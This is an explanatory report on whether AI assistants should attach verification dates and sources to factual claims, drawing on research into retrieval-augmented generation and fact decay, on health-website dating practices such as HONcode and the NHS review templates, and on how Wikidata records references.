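# Verification dates and sources for factual claims in AI advice

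## What a verification date and a source tell the reader

AI assistants tend to answer questions about fees, laws, medicines and software in the same tone, whether a claim comes from a government page they just opened or from training text several years old. A verification stamp would show the difference. It accompanies a claim and gives the source that a person or program checked it against and the date of the check. Whether AI systems should include such stamps with their advice is partly a question of design and partly one of honesty, because a stamp is itself a factual claim and can be false.

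In an invented example, a user asks an assistant on 10 July 2026 what a residence permit costs, and the assistant answers 180 euros. Without a source or date, the user can't tell whether this is today's fee, the fee from three years ago or the fee for a different permit. If the assistant adds only a link to the ministry's website, the user knows where to look, but not whether the assistant opened the page or whether the page supports the figure. If the answer is instead "180 euros, checked against the ministry's fee page on 10 January 2025", the user knows which page to check and that the last check was eighteen months ago.

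The user still does not know today's fee. The stamp refers to a check in January 2025, and if that check took place, the stamp stays true even if the ministry later raises its fees. But the date gives the user a reason to check again before paying.

Stamps of this kind already exist outside AI. According to a banner on the official UK legislation website, the text of the *Modern Slavery Act 2015* reflects "all changes known to be in force on or before 09 July 2026". The word "known" limits this statement to changes that the site's editorial team has recorded. The site also notes under the banner that some recorded changes may still be missing from the text, and directs the reader to a list of them. A lawyer can therefore tell what the check covered and who is responsible for it. The permit stamp is vaguer because it doesn't show whether a person or a program did the checking.

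### Five dates

The permit stamp contains one date, but four other dates could appear there and would look much the same to the user. The table lists a value for each of them in the invented case.

| Date | What it records | In the permit example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid time | The period during which a fact holds in the world | The fee is 180 euros from 1 January 2024 until the ministry changes it |
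| Publication date | The date a source gives for its own first appearance or last revision | The fee page carries the date 3 December 2023 |
| Retrieval date | The day on which someone or something fetched the source | 8 January 2025 |
| Verification date | The day on which someone or something compared the claim with the source | 10 January 2025 |
| Knowledge cutoff | The date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing | 30 June 2025 |

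The ministry published the page before the new fee took effect, so anyone who read it in mid-December 2023 and paid 180 euros that day paid the wrong amount. The check in January 2025 used a copy that the software had fetched two days earlier, so it would have missed a change made to the page on 9 January. A check against a stored copy can only confirm what the page said when the copy was fetched. The knowledge cutoff is the latest date in the table but the least relevant to the permit, because the training data may run to June 2025 without containing this fee page.

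The library of the University of Notre Dame Australia advises writers who use American Psychological Association (APA) style to cite a page's "last updated" date and ignore its "last reviewed" date, since a reviewer may have left the text alone. That makes sense for a bibliography, whose readers need to identify a version of the text. The permit applicant needs to know whether the fee is still current. If the ministry last edited its page in 2023 and last reviewed it this morning, only the review date shows that the page is good evidence of today's fee.

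Research on question answering adds the date of the question. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, separated the date of a model's training data, the date of the documents it consults and the date on which the user asks. The permit user already has the question date and needs only the date of the check to work out how old the evidence is. (Databases also record transaction time, the period during which the database held a fact as current, which starts to matter once an assistant stores facts between conversations.)

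### Recall, reading and inference

A verification date is the date of a check, and whether any check took place depends on how the model came by the claim. The model may recall the number 180 because it appeared near the name of this permit in the training text. It may read the number on a fee page that the software provides. Or it may infer the number, for instance by adding a 150-euro application fee from one page to a 30-euro card charge from another, although neither page contains the number 180.

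An AI assistant usually reads sources through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system combined two memories. The first, which they called parametric memory, was the language model itself, whose numerical weights hold what it learned in training. The second was an index of Wikipedia from December 2018, split into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A retriever converted each question into a list of numbers, found a small set of passages whose numbers matched best, and passed them to the model. The model then wrote its answer from the question and the passages, giving more weight to those that matched better. Lewis and colleagues also showed that the index can be replaced when the world changes, without changing the model. An assistant that searches the web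 before it answers works on the same principle, with a much larger and more current collection.

When a system reads a source before answering, its stamp can record the document, the fetch and perhaps a comparison, but the answer may still be out of date if the source is old. Zhang and Choi tested two systems that had learned from 2018 answers, using questions whose answers depend on time. One system relied on recall, and the other also retrieved passages from a Wikipedia copy of similar age. When scored against the correct answers for 2021 instead of those for 2018, the recalling system fell from 36.0 to 17.4 percent correct and the retrieving system from 37.9 to 17.1 percent.

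A single answer can also draw on both recall and reading. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, the system that Lewis and colleagues built still answered correctly 11.8 percent of the time, so it must have relied on recall, perhaps with some help from clues in the passages. If the system had listed those passages as its sources, the user would have had a wrong account of where the correct answer came from.

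An April 2026 post on the software blog tianpan.co proposes that an assistant label every claim by where it came from. A retrieved claim would carry the document and its date, a recalled one the words "from training data" with the reported cutoff, and an inferred one a note that the model had inferred it. The proposal assumes that the model can tell, as it writes, which kind of claim it is making. Nobody can reliably tell from the text alone. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out that when a document in front of the model also appeared in its training data, reading and recall can produce the same words. They tested nine models on Wikipedia passages, some from the training period and some later. Methods that used only the probability a model assigned to the text separated old passages from new ones hardly better than chance (0.55 to 0.60 on a scale where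 0.5 is chance), while methods that also used the model's internal states reached 0.71 to 0.95. Even the better result is of limited use for labelling claims, because it shows that the model had seen a passage in training, and the model may still be reading that passage from the document in front of it.

There is some evidence that models retain information about where an answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models a one-sentence document and a simple question, then asked each model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. A model that had just answered "Paris" credited the document if it gave the capital of France, and its own knowledge if the document was about something else. When the researchers deleted or replaced the document in the model's working memory between the answer and the follow-up question,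 the report never changed. When they instead copied in the stored state of the question and answer from another run, with identical words but a different document, the report followed the copied state in every case they counted. So the models drew on something left over from producing the answer rather than rereading the document to see whether it fitted. The experiments don't show whether this stored information records that the document was used or merely that a suitable document was there. They also covered only single facts in very short conversations, and an advice answer with twenty claims is a harder case.

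Which dates a claim can carry depends on how the model arrived at it. A claim the model recalled has no verification date, and the model's knowledge cutoff is not a substitute. A claim the model read on a page has a retrieval date, but it gets a verification date only when someone or something checks the finished sentence against that page. A claim the model inferred needs a date for each of its premises.

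### How claims age

Eighteen months is nothing for the boiling point of water and far too long for an exchange rate. A simple model puts numbers on the difference. Suppose that facts of a certain kind change at a constant rate *r* per year, so that in any short time d*t* a fraction *r* d*t* of the facts still standing will change. The share *P* that survives then obeys d*P*/d*t* = −*rP*, and a claim that was right when someone checked it *t* years ago still holds with probability

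P(t) = exp(−rt).

If a fact changes once every five years on average (*r* = 0.2), a claim checked nine months ago has an 86 percent probability of still being correct. If it changes once a year on average (*r* = 1), the probability is 47 percent. The permit stamp is eighteen months old, which lowers these figures to 74 and 22 percent. All four figures assume that the check was sound. If the checker misreads one page in twenty, the 74 percent falls to about 70.

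The formula also shows when a date is worth printing. If a fact has *r* = 0.02, the chance that it still holds is 99.8 percent one month after a check and 97 percent after eighteen months, so the user would act the same way in either case. If *r* = 1, the chances are 92 and 22 percent, so whether to rely on the claim depends on the date. A user who wants to be 90 percent sure can accept a check up to about six months old at *r* = 0.2, and up to 38 days old at *r* = 1. These limits are shorter for a claim inferred from several facts that can each change. If the 180 euros is the sum of two charges that change independently, each with *r* = 0.2, the chance that both are unchanged after eighteen months is 55 percent.

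We can estimate *r* from the 322 questions that Zhang and Choi used. Of these, 157 had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018, which gives *r* ≈ 0.22 a year. Those questions were picked because their answers change, so facts in general will change more slowly. Rates also vary widely around any such average. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, followed 11,157 facts through the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles. The median lifetime was ten years for fields in the summary boxes, 93 days for section summaries, and 43 days for opening sentences. Some of that turnover is only rewriting, since the method counts a fact as replaced whenever the new text differs enough in meaning from the old, but rewriting can hardly explain so large a gap.

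Using the wrong decay rate can be worse than ignoring age. In a test on artificial data, Karhade ranked facts by relevance and applied one decay rate to all of them. This scored 0.015 on a standard measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.274 when age was ignored, because permanent facts were ranked at the bottom for being old. Separate rates for different kinds of fact raised the score to 0.260, still slightly below the score for ignoring age. *Chronofy* (2026), a design for retrieval systems, uses the same exponential curve with a separate coefficient for each type of fact, which shrinks to zero for something like a blood type.

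The simple formula's weak point is its assumption of a constant rate. Karhade fitted a more general curve, exp(−(*t*/τ)^κ), where τ sets the time scale and κ = 1 gives the simple formula. In nearly every group of facts κ was below 1, which means that facts that have lasted longer are less likely to change next. With κ = 0.5 and τ = 1 year, for example, a brand-new fact has a 37 percent chance of surviving its first year, while a fact that has already held for four years has a 79 percent chance of surviving one more. This may be partly because the fast-changing facts in a mixed group drop out first. For the permit, it therefore helps to have the start of the valid time next to the verification date. A fee that has stood since 2010 deserves more trust than one set last year, even if someone checked both on the same day.

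The exception in Karhade's data was chemotherapy drugs in simulated patient records, where treatment follows a schedule and the chance of a change rises with time. Official fees may well be closer to this pattern. If the ministry revises its fees every 1 January, a user relying on a check from 10 January 2025 mainly needs to know that one New Year has passed since then, and the exact number of months matters very little.

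### Three versions of the norm

The strictest version of the norm requires a verification date and source for every factual claim. An answer about the permit would include them for the fee, the processing time, the office address, and even the statement that the country belongs to the European Union. This spares writers from deciding which claims need a date and source, so a reader who finds them missing knows it isn't because the writer thought the claim didn't need them.

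A narrower version would stamp only claims that change or carry high stakes. The APA rule on retrieval dates already works like this. According to Tilburg University's *Retrieval dates in references to online sources*, authors give a retrieval date only for a source that is designed to change and has no archived version. *Fact Verification & Freshness*, a guide for contributors to a small documentation site about language models, applies the idea to single facts. An explanation of what a language model is needs no date, but a price, a limit or a model name must have a source and the date a contributor last checked it. The guide's motto is "An old date is a feature", because an old date prompts the reader to check again. Contributors may not update a date without repeating the check.

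The selective version works only if something can identify the changeable claims. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, collected 4,757 questions in seven languages and labelled each as evergreen or mutable. Some answers in older test sets had gone out of date, as when the Greek Super League went from 18 teams to 14 and South Africa replaced Nigeria as Africa's largest economy. A small classifier they trained for the task scored 0.906 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random guessing scored 0.637. Among general models of the time, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.875 and GPT-4.1 0.807, though a few smaller ones did worse than guessing. The models had to be asked directly whether an answer could change, because their uncertainty while answering was only weakly related to this (correlations of 0.17 to 0.35). Sorting claims by changeability therefore looks feasible,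 but sorting them by stakes is a separate problem. The maximum dose of a common painkiller hardly ever changes, for example, and a user might still want to know who checked it.

In the remaining version, the answer itself has no annotations, but the user or another program can open a machine-readable record behind it on request. *EA-Graph* (2026), a memory design for AI agents that write software, shows what such a record could hold. It gives every fact an evidence grade (unknown, partial or proven) and a separate freshness mark (fresh or stale). An answer that rests on several facts takes the weakest evidence grade among them, and nothing a language model produced can be entered as proven. Separating evidence from freshness suits the permit case well, because the evidence there was an official page and the only problem is its age.

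The dates in such a record may be as useful to programs that read it as they are to people. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) summarises work by Ahmed and colleagues (2026), who found that outdated documents led models to abandon correct answers, and that stating explicitly when the old evidence stopped applying helped the larger models.

The designs handle stale claims differently. In *EA-Graph*, the system refuses any query that depends on a stale fact and names what it must rebuild first. The contributors' guide would print the claim with its old date and leave the decision to the reader. Refusal is reasonable for a coding agent, which can reread the changed file. A person asking about a permit is probably better off with "180 euros in January 2025" and a link than with no figure, provided they notice the date.

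Every version of the norm is justified by what a stamp lets users do. They can judge the age of a claim against how quickly such things change. This is the first step towards calibrated trust, which is higher when the answer is right and lower when it is wrong. They can also repeat the check, since they know which page to open. And if the clerk at the counter asks for 210 euros, they can find out what went wrong, which would be hard without a source and a date. The ministry's page may have been out of date in January 2025, the assistant may have misread it, or the fee may have gone up since. The ministry is at fault in the first case and the assistant in the second. In the third nobody is, except perhaps the user for ignoring an eighteen-month-old date.

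The main worries are that verification dates and sources will clutter answers, that users will treat a date as a guarantee, and that models will produce false dates and sources. Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that a reader who sees only the text cannot reliably tell the false ones from the honest ones.

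## Review dates on health websites

Medical editors began asking for sources and dates on health advice in the 1990s, when the web allowed anyone to publish it. *Assessing, controlling, and assuring the quality of medical information on the Internet* (Silberg, Lundberg and Musacchio, 1997), an editorial in JAMA, proposed four benchmarks. Authorship meant naming the writers, with their affiliations and credentials. Attribution meant listing the references and sources for all content. Disclosure covered owners, sponsors, advertising and conflicts of interest. The benchmark for currency read: "Dates that content was posted and updated should be indicated."

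A publisher can meet that last benchmark without checking anything, because Silberg and colleagues asked for publication dates, not verification dates. If someone corrects a spelling mistake on a ten-year-old page about asthma, the publisher can truthfully print today's date as the update date, even if nobody has compared the treatment advice with current guidelines.

Health On the Net, a foundation in Geneva, left the same gap in the rules for its HONcode certificate. The fourth of eight principles in an April 1997 version of the foundation's *The HONcode in brief* reads in part: "The date when a clinical page was last modified will be clearly displayed". Publishers also had to give clear references to source data "where appropriate". The European Commission came closer to requiring a check in *eEurope 2002* (2002), its quality criteria for health websites. It wanted the "date of up-date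 clearly displayed for each page and/or item as relevant", and added "Regular checking of relevance of information". But the date shown was still that of the last update, so a publisher could check a page, find nothing to change and leave readers no sign that the check had happened.

### The HONcode certificate

The Commission noted that a code of conduct brings limited benefit without enforcement, and left enforcement to others. The Health On the Net foundation enforced its own code. *Evolution of health web certification through the HONcode experience* (Boyer, Baujard and Geissbuhler, 2011) describes the procedure from inside the foundation. A publisher applied voluntarily, the foundation's staff reviewed the site and listed what was missing, and the publisher received a seal after making the changes. The certificate lasted one year. If the next review found a breach and the webmaster ignored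 the warning, the site could lose its seal. By the end of 2010 the foundation had certified more than 7,400 sites in 102 countries.

The foundation kept the genuine image of the seal on its own server and linked it to a certificate there, because a dishonest publisher could copy the picture. It had no such control over the dates. Kamel Boulos, Roudsari and colleagues (2001), in *The Use of Quality Benchmarking in Assessing Web Resources*, described webmasters who used JavaScript to print the current date after the words "last updated", so that the page always appeared to have been updated that day. A reader could detect this only by coming back on another day.

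In 2008 the foundation and the French National Health Authority compared certified sites with French health sites that had never applied. Six to eight months after certification, 89 percent of the certified sites followed all eight principles, against 0.6 percent of the others. Publishers who apply are presumably already more willing to follow the rules, so certification can't account for the whole difference. The other 11 percent of certified sites were breaking at least one principle while their certificates were still valid.

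Health On the Net closed on 15 December 2022 because the foundation could no longer maintain the service, according to the notice on its website quoted in Cherian (2023), *Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued'*. The Australasian Menopause Society had held a Health On the Net certificate for 17 years. The society still lists the foundation's principles on its page *HON Affiliation* and declares that it follows them, but the foundation no longer checks whether it does.

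### How many sites showed dates

The US government tried to measure how widely publishers had adopted such rules. Objective 11-4 of Healthy People 2010, its set of national health goals for the decade, was to raise the share of health websites that disclose the information people need to judge the sites' quality. Mathematica Policy Research's *Estimating the Proportion of Health-Related Websites Disclosing Information* (2006) reports the results.

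The researchers started with 3,608 health websites that Americans had visited in October 2005. They split these into the 213 most popular, which received 60 percent of all visits, and the other 3,395, then sampled each group at random. Of the 150 sites Mathematica Policy Research selected, 48 were unsuitable, mostly because they had too little health information or required registration. That left 52 popular sites and 50 others.

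On each site, a reviewer opened three randomly chosen items of health content. A site met the updating criterion only if all three showed the date of creation and a date on which someone had "reviewed, updated, modified, or revised" the item. Copyright dates did not count, because a trial run had shown that publishers often gave a year or a range of years without connecting it to when the content was written or updated. Of the 102 sites, 66 displayed copyright dates on their health pages.

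One of the 102 sites met the criterion. When the results are weighted to represent all 3,608 sites, fewer than 5 percent showed a creation date on all three items, and about 3 percent showed an update date on all three. Among the popular sites, 19 percent showed an update date on all three items, compared with 2 percent of the rest. If visits were spread evenly across the sites in each group, about 12 percent of visits went to a site that consistently showed update dates. The test was strict, since a site with dates on only two of its three items failed, but even the popular sites showed an average of only 2.1 of the six required dates, and the rest showed 0.9.

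The government ran a similar review for the following decade's goals. *Making Quality Health Websites a National Public Health Priority* (2016) covers 100 of the most visited US health sites. Of these, 25 displayed a creation date and 28 displayed a date of review or update. Four displayed both, as the criterion required, so 51 displayed neither. The increase from 19 to 28 percent is weak evidence of progress, because the samples differed and the margin of error puts the later figure between 19 and 37 percent.

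Researchers still score health information against the JAMA benchmarks, which *Informational Quality of YouTube Content on Partial Meniscectomy Remains Inadequate* describes as one of the primary tools for this purpose. Many publishers do not follow them. According to *Quality assessment of available Internet information on early orthodontic treatment*, 2 of 82 websites of orthodontists and dental clinics met the benchmark for currency.

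### "Last reviewed" and "next review due"

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) now dates web pages with a two-line template, given in *Know that a page is up to date*: "Page last reviewed: 15 March 2025" and "Next review due: 15 March 2028". Editors may not use the template when they have changed something on a page without reviewing all of it. For health content, a review means going back to the clinical evidence, and a clinician must sign off any change to the clinical content. Correcting a spelling mistake therefore doesn't change the review date, but a full review does, even if the text stays the same. Ireland's Health Service Executive recommends the same two lines in its guide *Content presentation*. Some pages on the website of NHS-Galleri, a British trial of a cancer blood test, also show a "last updated" date, which may reflect only a corrected typo or a repaired link, according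 to the site's *About reviews and updates*.

The NHS template gives a review date but no source, and a verification stamp needs both. Under the NHS's *Content policy*, readers who want the resources behind a page have to ask the website team for them. The date also applies to the whole page, so a reader who cares about one dose on a long page has to trust that the reviewer looked at that number too.

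### Dates and accuracy

The link between dates and accuracy was weak in the studies that compared them. Kunst, Groot and colleagues (2002), in *Accuracy of information on apparently credible websites*, compared 121 websites on five topics, including ankle sprains and emergency contraception, with published medical guidelines. Sources appeared on 93 percent of the sites, and dates of posting and updating appeared on 49 percent. Sites with such features tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was "slight or at best moderate". The researchers graded accuracy by how many guideline statements a site covered, so a short page with no errors could still get a poor grade.

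*Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet* (Fallis and Frické, 2002) examined 100 pages on treating fever in children. The HONcode seal, a web address for organisations (such as .org) and a copyright notice were associated with accuracy, but lack of currency was not associated with inaccuracy. The copyright notice was a better indicator than currency even though the federal reviewers had good reason to disregard it as a date, perhaps because careful publishers are more likely to include one.

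In the most discouraging study, *Commonly cited website quality criteria are not effective*, Bernstam and colleagues (2008) scored 343 breast cancer pages on 15 criteria, which included authorship, date of creation and date of last modification, according to Medical Xpress (2008). Two clinicians found 41 false statements on 18 of the pages. No criterion or combination of criteria reliably identified those 18. Pages that met more criteria were slightly less likely to contain an error (*r* = −0.128), but the total score explained only 1.6 percent of the variation. The page's topic predicted errors much better, with the odds of an error 15.6 times as high on pages that covered complementary and alternative medicine. With only 18 faulty pages, though, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from any single criterion.

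By contrast, *Infant Feeding Websites and Apps* reports that more recently revised websites and apps scored higher for quality. That comparison used the age of the revision, whereas Kunst and colleagues recorded only whether a site displayed dates, so a page last updated in 1996 counts the same as one updated last week. The result from Kunst and colleagues is a good reason not to treat the presence of a date as a mark of quality, but it doesn't show whether readers would do better if they compared the date with how quickly treatments change.

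### Whether readers look

A review date only helps readers who notice it, and most don't make a habit of checking. Pew Research Center's *Online Health Search 2006* (2006) reported that about 15 percent of Americans who looked for health information online said they always checked its source and date. Another 10 percent said they did so most of the time, and the remaining three quarters said sometimes, hardly ever or never. In 2001 a quarter said they always checked, though Pew used a somewhat different method that year. College graduates were more likely to say they always checked (20 percent) than people with a high school diploma (9 percent).

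People may do even less than these answers suggest. For *How do consumers search for and appraise health information*, Eysenbach and Köhler (2002) held focus groups with 21 internet users and watched 17 people search for answers to health questions in a laboratory. *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility* reports that users named updated content among the things that would make them trust a site, but almost entirely neglected such signs when they searched. They spent a median of 37 seconds on a site. According to California Healthline's *Patients Often Use 'Suboptimal' Techniques to Search for Health Information Online*, the researchers acknowledged that participants may have felt pressed for time and might look harder when their own health was at stake.

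*Health misinformation, digital health literacy, and attitudes toward science among university students* reports a survey of 407 students. When asked how they judge health information, 49 percent named up-to-date content, making it the most common criterion. Nobody observed whether they applied it, so the same gap between stated and actual habits may affect this result.

Displaying a source may not change how much readers trust a message either. For *The effect of source credibility on consumers' perceptions* (2006), researchers in Ohio gave 519 people short messages about preventing lung cancer. Some messages named a respected national organisation as the source, and others, with identical text, came from a generic web page. Readers rated both about equally for trustworthiness and truthfulness. Liao and Fu (2011), in *Effects of Aging and Individual Differences on Credibility Judgment*,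 found that people aged 62 to 80 paid less attention to a page's design and source details than people in their late teens or twenties did, and more often simply accepted the facts they read. The experiment had 16 people in each group and altered design and source details together, so it can't isolate the effect of a date.

Users probably overlook review dates partly because of page layout. When the NHS tested review dates in 2018, it first put them near the footer, below a dividing line, and users didn't notice them. After the designers removed the line and moved the dates closer to the text, users read them and called them helpful. This shows that people will look at a well-placed date, but it doesn't show that they rely less on a page with an old one.

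### Keeping a review date true

A review date is true only if someone did the review, so a publisher has to assign the review to a particular person. On the NHS website, at least one clinician must confirm that clinical information is accurate before it goes online, and two must approve new content and major changes. Readers see the dates but not the clinicians' names. Liverpool John Moores University describes a similar arrangement for its own web pages in *Review and maintain your content*. Each page's owner agrees a review date with a subject expert and other interested staff. The university recommends sending the reminder to a group rather than one person, which is sensible because staff change jobs.

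Missing a review date must also carry a penalty. Health On the Net could withdraw its seal, and the university's web team can take an outdated page offline. The NHS requires a review of all editorial content at least every three years and prints the deadline so that anyone can see when a review is late. In July 2026, the page that sets out this rule was still online, although its own review was nine months overdue. It gave 14 October 2022 as the date of its last review and 14 October 2025 as the date of the next.

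## Wikidata references and Content Credentials

In Wikidata, each fact can have its own source and date, whereas the NHS dates whole pages and prints no sources on them. Wikidata is a free database that belongs to the same foundation as Wikipedia, and volunteers and automated accounts ("bots") maintain it. *Assessing the Quality of Sources in Wikidata Across Languages* (Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's search engine, Siri and Alexa among the services that use it, so many people have probably had an answer from Wikidata without knowing it.

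Content Credentials are a technical standard for pictures, recordings and documents, in which a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made the file. People call both this record and a Wikidata reference "provenance", but only the Wikidata reference gives the source of a claim. A permit applicant could therefore rely on a document with valid credentials and still pay the wrong fee.

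### A statement about Marie Curie

Wikidata's entry for Marie Curie includes the statement that she received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The core of the statement is a triple of subject (Marie Curie), property (award received) and value (Nobel Prize in Physics). The statement also has a list of qualifiers and a list of references, either of which can be empty, according to Wikimedia's description of the data format.

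Qualifiers add detail to the triple. Here they give the point in time of the award, the people who shared it and the prize money. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, use a compact notation, in which part of the statement looks like this:

(Marie Curie, award received, Nobel Prize in Physics) [point in time: 1903, together with: Pierre Curie, together with: Henri Becquerel]

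About a fifth of the 1.62 billion statements in Wikidata had at least one qualifier in January 2025. Some qualifiers, like the prize money, can be dropped without harm, but others limit the claim. Falquet and Aljalbout give the example of an IBM web address that is the company's official website only for Germany. A program that copies the triple without the qualifier ends up with a false claim. The permit fee in the earlier example would also need a limiting qualifier, "start time: 1 January 2024", because the 180-euro fee does not apply to all dates.

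The references come last. The first one for Curie's prize contains a "reference URL" (a web page's address) and a "retrieved" date. Other references use "stated in", which names a source that has its own Wikidata entry. The painter Diego Velázquez's date of birth, for instance, is "stated in" the Spanish Biographical Dictionary. According to Wikidata's *stated in (P248)*, an editor who uses this property is claiming that the source contains the information.

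The Curie statement therefore has two dates, one for the prize and one for the web page.

### The same record in PROV

PROV is a general vocabulary for provenance that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, published in 2013. It describes a history with three kinds of thing. An entity is something that has an origin, such as a web page, a statement or a file. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities, as when someone edits a database. An agent is the person, organisation or program responsible. In PROV's own notation, slightly simplified, the Curie record could look like this:

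```
entity(page)
entity(statement)
activity(edit)
agent(editor)
used(edit, page)
wasGeneratedBy(statement, edit)
wasAssociatedWith(edit, editor)
wasDerivedFrom(statement, page)
```

The editor carried out an edit that used the page and produced the statement, which therefore derives from the page.

Wikidata links each statement to its references with PROV's "wasDerivedFrom" relation, as *SQuIREL* (Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão, 2026) describes. In 2012, while Wikidata's developers were still designing its data format, a correspondent on a W3C mailing list advised Vrandečić, who led the project, to align the format with PROV so that other systems could use the records more easily.

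The edit and the editor appear in a separate page history, which is hard to use in bulk. *RQSS* (2024), a scoring system for Wikidata references, had to read the history off the website page by page. For the largest collection, on genes and proteins, its developers gave up after three attempts and more than 90 days of processing. Even a complete history would show only that someone added or changed a reference for, say, Curie's awards, not which award the reference was for.

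"Derived from" also claims more than Wikidata requires of its editors. According to Wikidata's *Help:Sources*, references exist to "back up the data". An editor may enter from memory that Curie won the prize and then cite a page that supports it, even though the statement didn't come from that page. A reader who only wants to check the claim has little reason to care, but if an AI assistant's record uses "derived from" in both cases, nobody can tell from it whether the assistant read the claim in the source or recalled it.

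PROV can record the check that Wikidata leaves out. In the permit example, fetching the fee page on 8 January 2025 would be one activity, and comparing the figure with the fetched copy on 10 January would be another, each with its own date and agent. Together they would make a complete verification stamp. But PROV is only a vocabulary, and anyone can use it to describe a comparison that never took place.

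ClaimReview is a third way of attaching a date to a claim, and it adds a verdict. It is a set of web page labels for fact-checking organisations, introduced in 2015 by schema.org, a project for shared web vocabularies. If a newspaper examines a rumour that residence permits are free, it can label the rumour as the claim reviewed, "false" as the rating, and add the name of whoever spread the rumour and the date of the article. A program can then display the verdict without interpreting the article. A verdict implies that someone compared the claim with evidence, which a Wikidata reference does not. But the date is when the article was published, and the evidence is in the article's text rather than the labels. Fact-checkers also choose claims that people dispute, so an ordinary office address is unlikely to get a ClaimReview label. Google used to show the verdicts in its search results, but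 announced in June 2025 that it would stop.

### Do the references support the claims?

Amaral and colleagues checked whether Wikidata's references meet the guidelines. They called a reference relevant if its source states the claim or lets a reader conclude that it is true, which is nearly what this report means by support. They drew 2,310 references from a copy of Wikidata dated 16 April 2020, with 385 in each of six languages (English, Dutch, Swedish, Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese).

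When a link led to structured data, a script checked the relevant fields for the claim's subject, property and value. The script settled 71 percent of the English references but only 8 percent of the Dutch ones, most of which led to museums and other cultural institutions. For each remaining reference, five workers hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, opened the page and answered whether it contained all three parts of the claim, and the majority decided. To test the workers, the researchers graded 45 references per language themselves.

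Overall, almost 92 percent of the references were relevant, ranging from 87 percent for Dutch to 95 percent for Swedish. The sample included only references with working links, and 13 percent of the links that the researchers had found did not work, so a reader who picks references at random will find a relevant source less often. It also gave the six languages equal weight, although Japanese sources make up only about 0.2 percent of Wikidata's references.

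The differences between types of reference were much larger than those between languages.

| How the reference leads to its source | Relevant | Rated very easy to use |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the Wikipedia page from which someone imported the claim | 98% | 77% |
| Direct link to an outside page | 90% | 38% |
| "Stated in" alone, without a link or catalogue number | 26% | 0% |

The references in the last row name a source but give no link, so the researchers supplied one themselves, usually the source's official website. A worker checking a painter's date of birth might have landed on the home page of a biographical dictionary and reasonably reported that the date was not there, even if the dictionary contains it. The 26 percent therefore shows that a source's name is of little use to someone who wants to repeat a check, not that three quarters of these sources fail to support their claims.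 The problem is limited to a small group of references, because although "Stated in" appears in about 86 percent of all references, it mostly appears with a link or a catalogue number, and more than 90 percent of references have one or the other.

The 98 percent for Wikipedia links is weak evidence of good sourcing, because if a program copied a birthplace from a Wikipedia article, the article would be expected to contain it. Wikidata's sourcing policy rules out such imports as references, and Nwachukwu and colleagues exclude them from their measure of how well an entry is sourced. The reader still has to find out where Wikipedia got the claim. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) examined about 100,000 claims from the main text of 1,500 articles on people, and found that the cited sources that could be retrieved did not support about 27 percent of the claims. If that rate also held for imported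 facts, a reader could trace only about 72 of every 100 through Wikipedia to a supporting source (0.98 × 0.73). The true figure may be higher, since dates and places of birth are easier to source than most sentences in a biography.

Relevant sources are not always authoritative. Amaral and colleagues classified the author and publisher of each source and judged about 67 percent of the sources authoritative. The share was 95 percent for Dutch references and 91 percent for English ones, but 55 percent for Spanish and 52 percent for Japanese, mainly because so many of those led back to Wikipedia.

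The researchers also trained a small neural network to predict a reference's relevance without opening the page, using features such as the web domain and the structure of the reference. It was right 94.3 percent of the time, but a program that called every reference relevant would have been right almost 92 percent of the time. A person or program still has to read the sources to find the unsupported claims.

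### Measurements since the 2021 audit

*RQSS* scored samples from January 2022 on many criteria that software can measure, such as whether links work and whether references follow Wikidata's formatting rules. The average score was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score gives equal weight to very different criteria, including whether the names of reference properties have translations, and leaves out relevance because people have to judge it. The average therefore doesn't measure the percentage of references that are good.

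In random samples of Wikidata, 77 percent of statements had a reference, the same share that Amaral and colleagues found in a 2020 copy of it. About 97 percent of the external links worked. But fewer than 1 percent of the referenced statements had more than one reference, so a reader who doubts the source usually has no second one to check.

No newer study repeats the 2021 audit's comparison of claims with sources across Wikidata. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* compared claims with sources, but for Wikipedia's prose. The best estimate of how often a Wikidata reference supports its claim therefore still comes from data more than six years old, and bots can add millions of statements in that time.

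### Why "retrieved" is not "verified"

Wikidata defines its *retrieved (P813)* property as the "date or point in time that information was retrieved from a database or website", and lists "visited at", "viewed on" and "date accessed" as other names for it. None of these implies that anyone compared the finished statement with the source, so this report calls it a retrieval date.

How closely a retrieval date approximates a verification date depends on who or what made the entry. If a bot copies a protein's catalogue number from one database field to another, fetching the value and checking it are almost the same act, so the retrieval date is nearly as good as a verification date. If a person reads a long biography and types in a year from it, the date shows that they opened the page, but they may have misread it. Bots account for a large part of Wikidata. Among the randomly sampled references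 for which *RQSS* found an edit history, accounts without "bot" in their names had made the latest edit to about 43 percent, so bots had presumably made the latest edit to most of the others.

A bot can also repeat the same mistake across many entries. If it read the wrong column of a government table and recorded application fees as permit fees, every entry would have a correct retrieval date and a working link but a false value.

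Many statements can also share one reference, including its date. Wikidata stores references as separate objects and links statements to them, so Velázquez's dates of birth and death share a reference. About 70 percent of the references in the random samples belonged to more than one statement, and in the largest sample 418,196 statements shared a single reference. A program may have compared all of those statements with the source, but no person did so by hand.

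The retrieval date can also stay in place after the value changes. If an editor changes a fee from 180 to 210 euros but leaves the old reference, the new number appears with the old date, as if it had come from the same source page. The Wikidata page history shows the change, but a program that downloads only the current statement doesn't retrieve that history.

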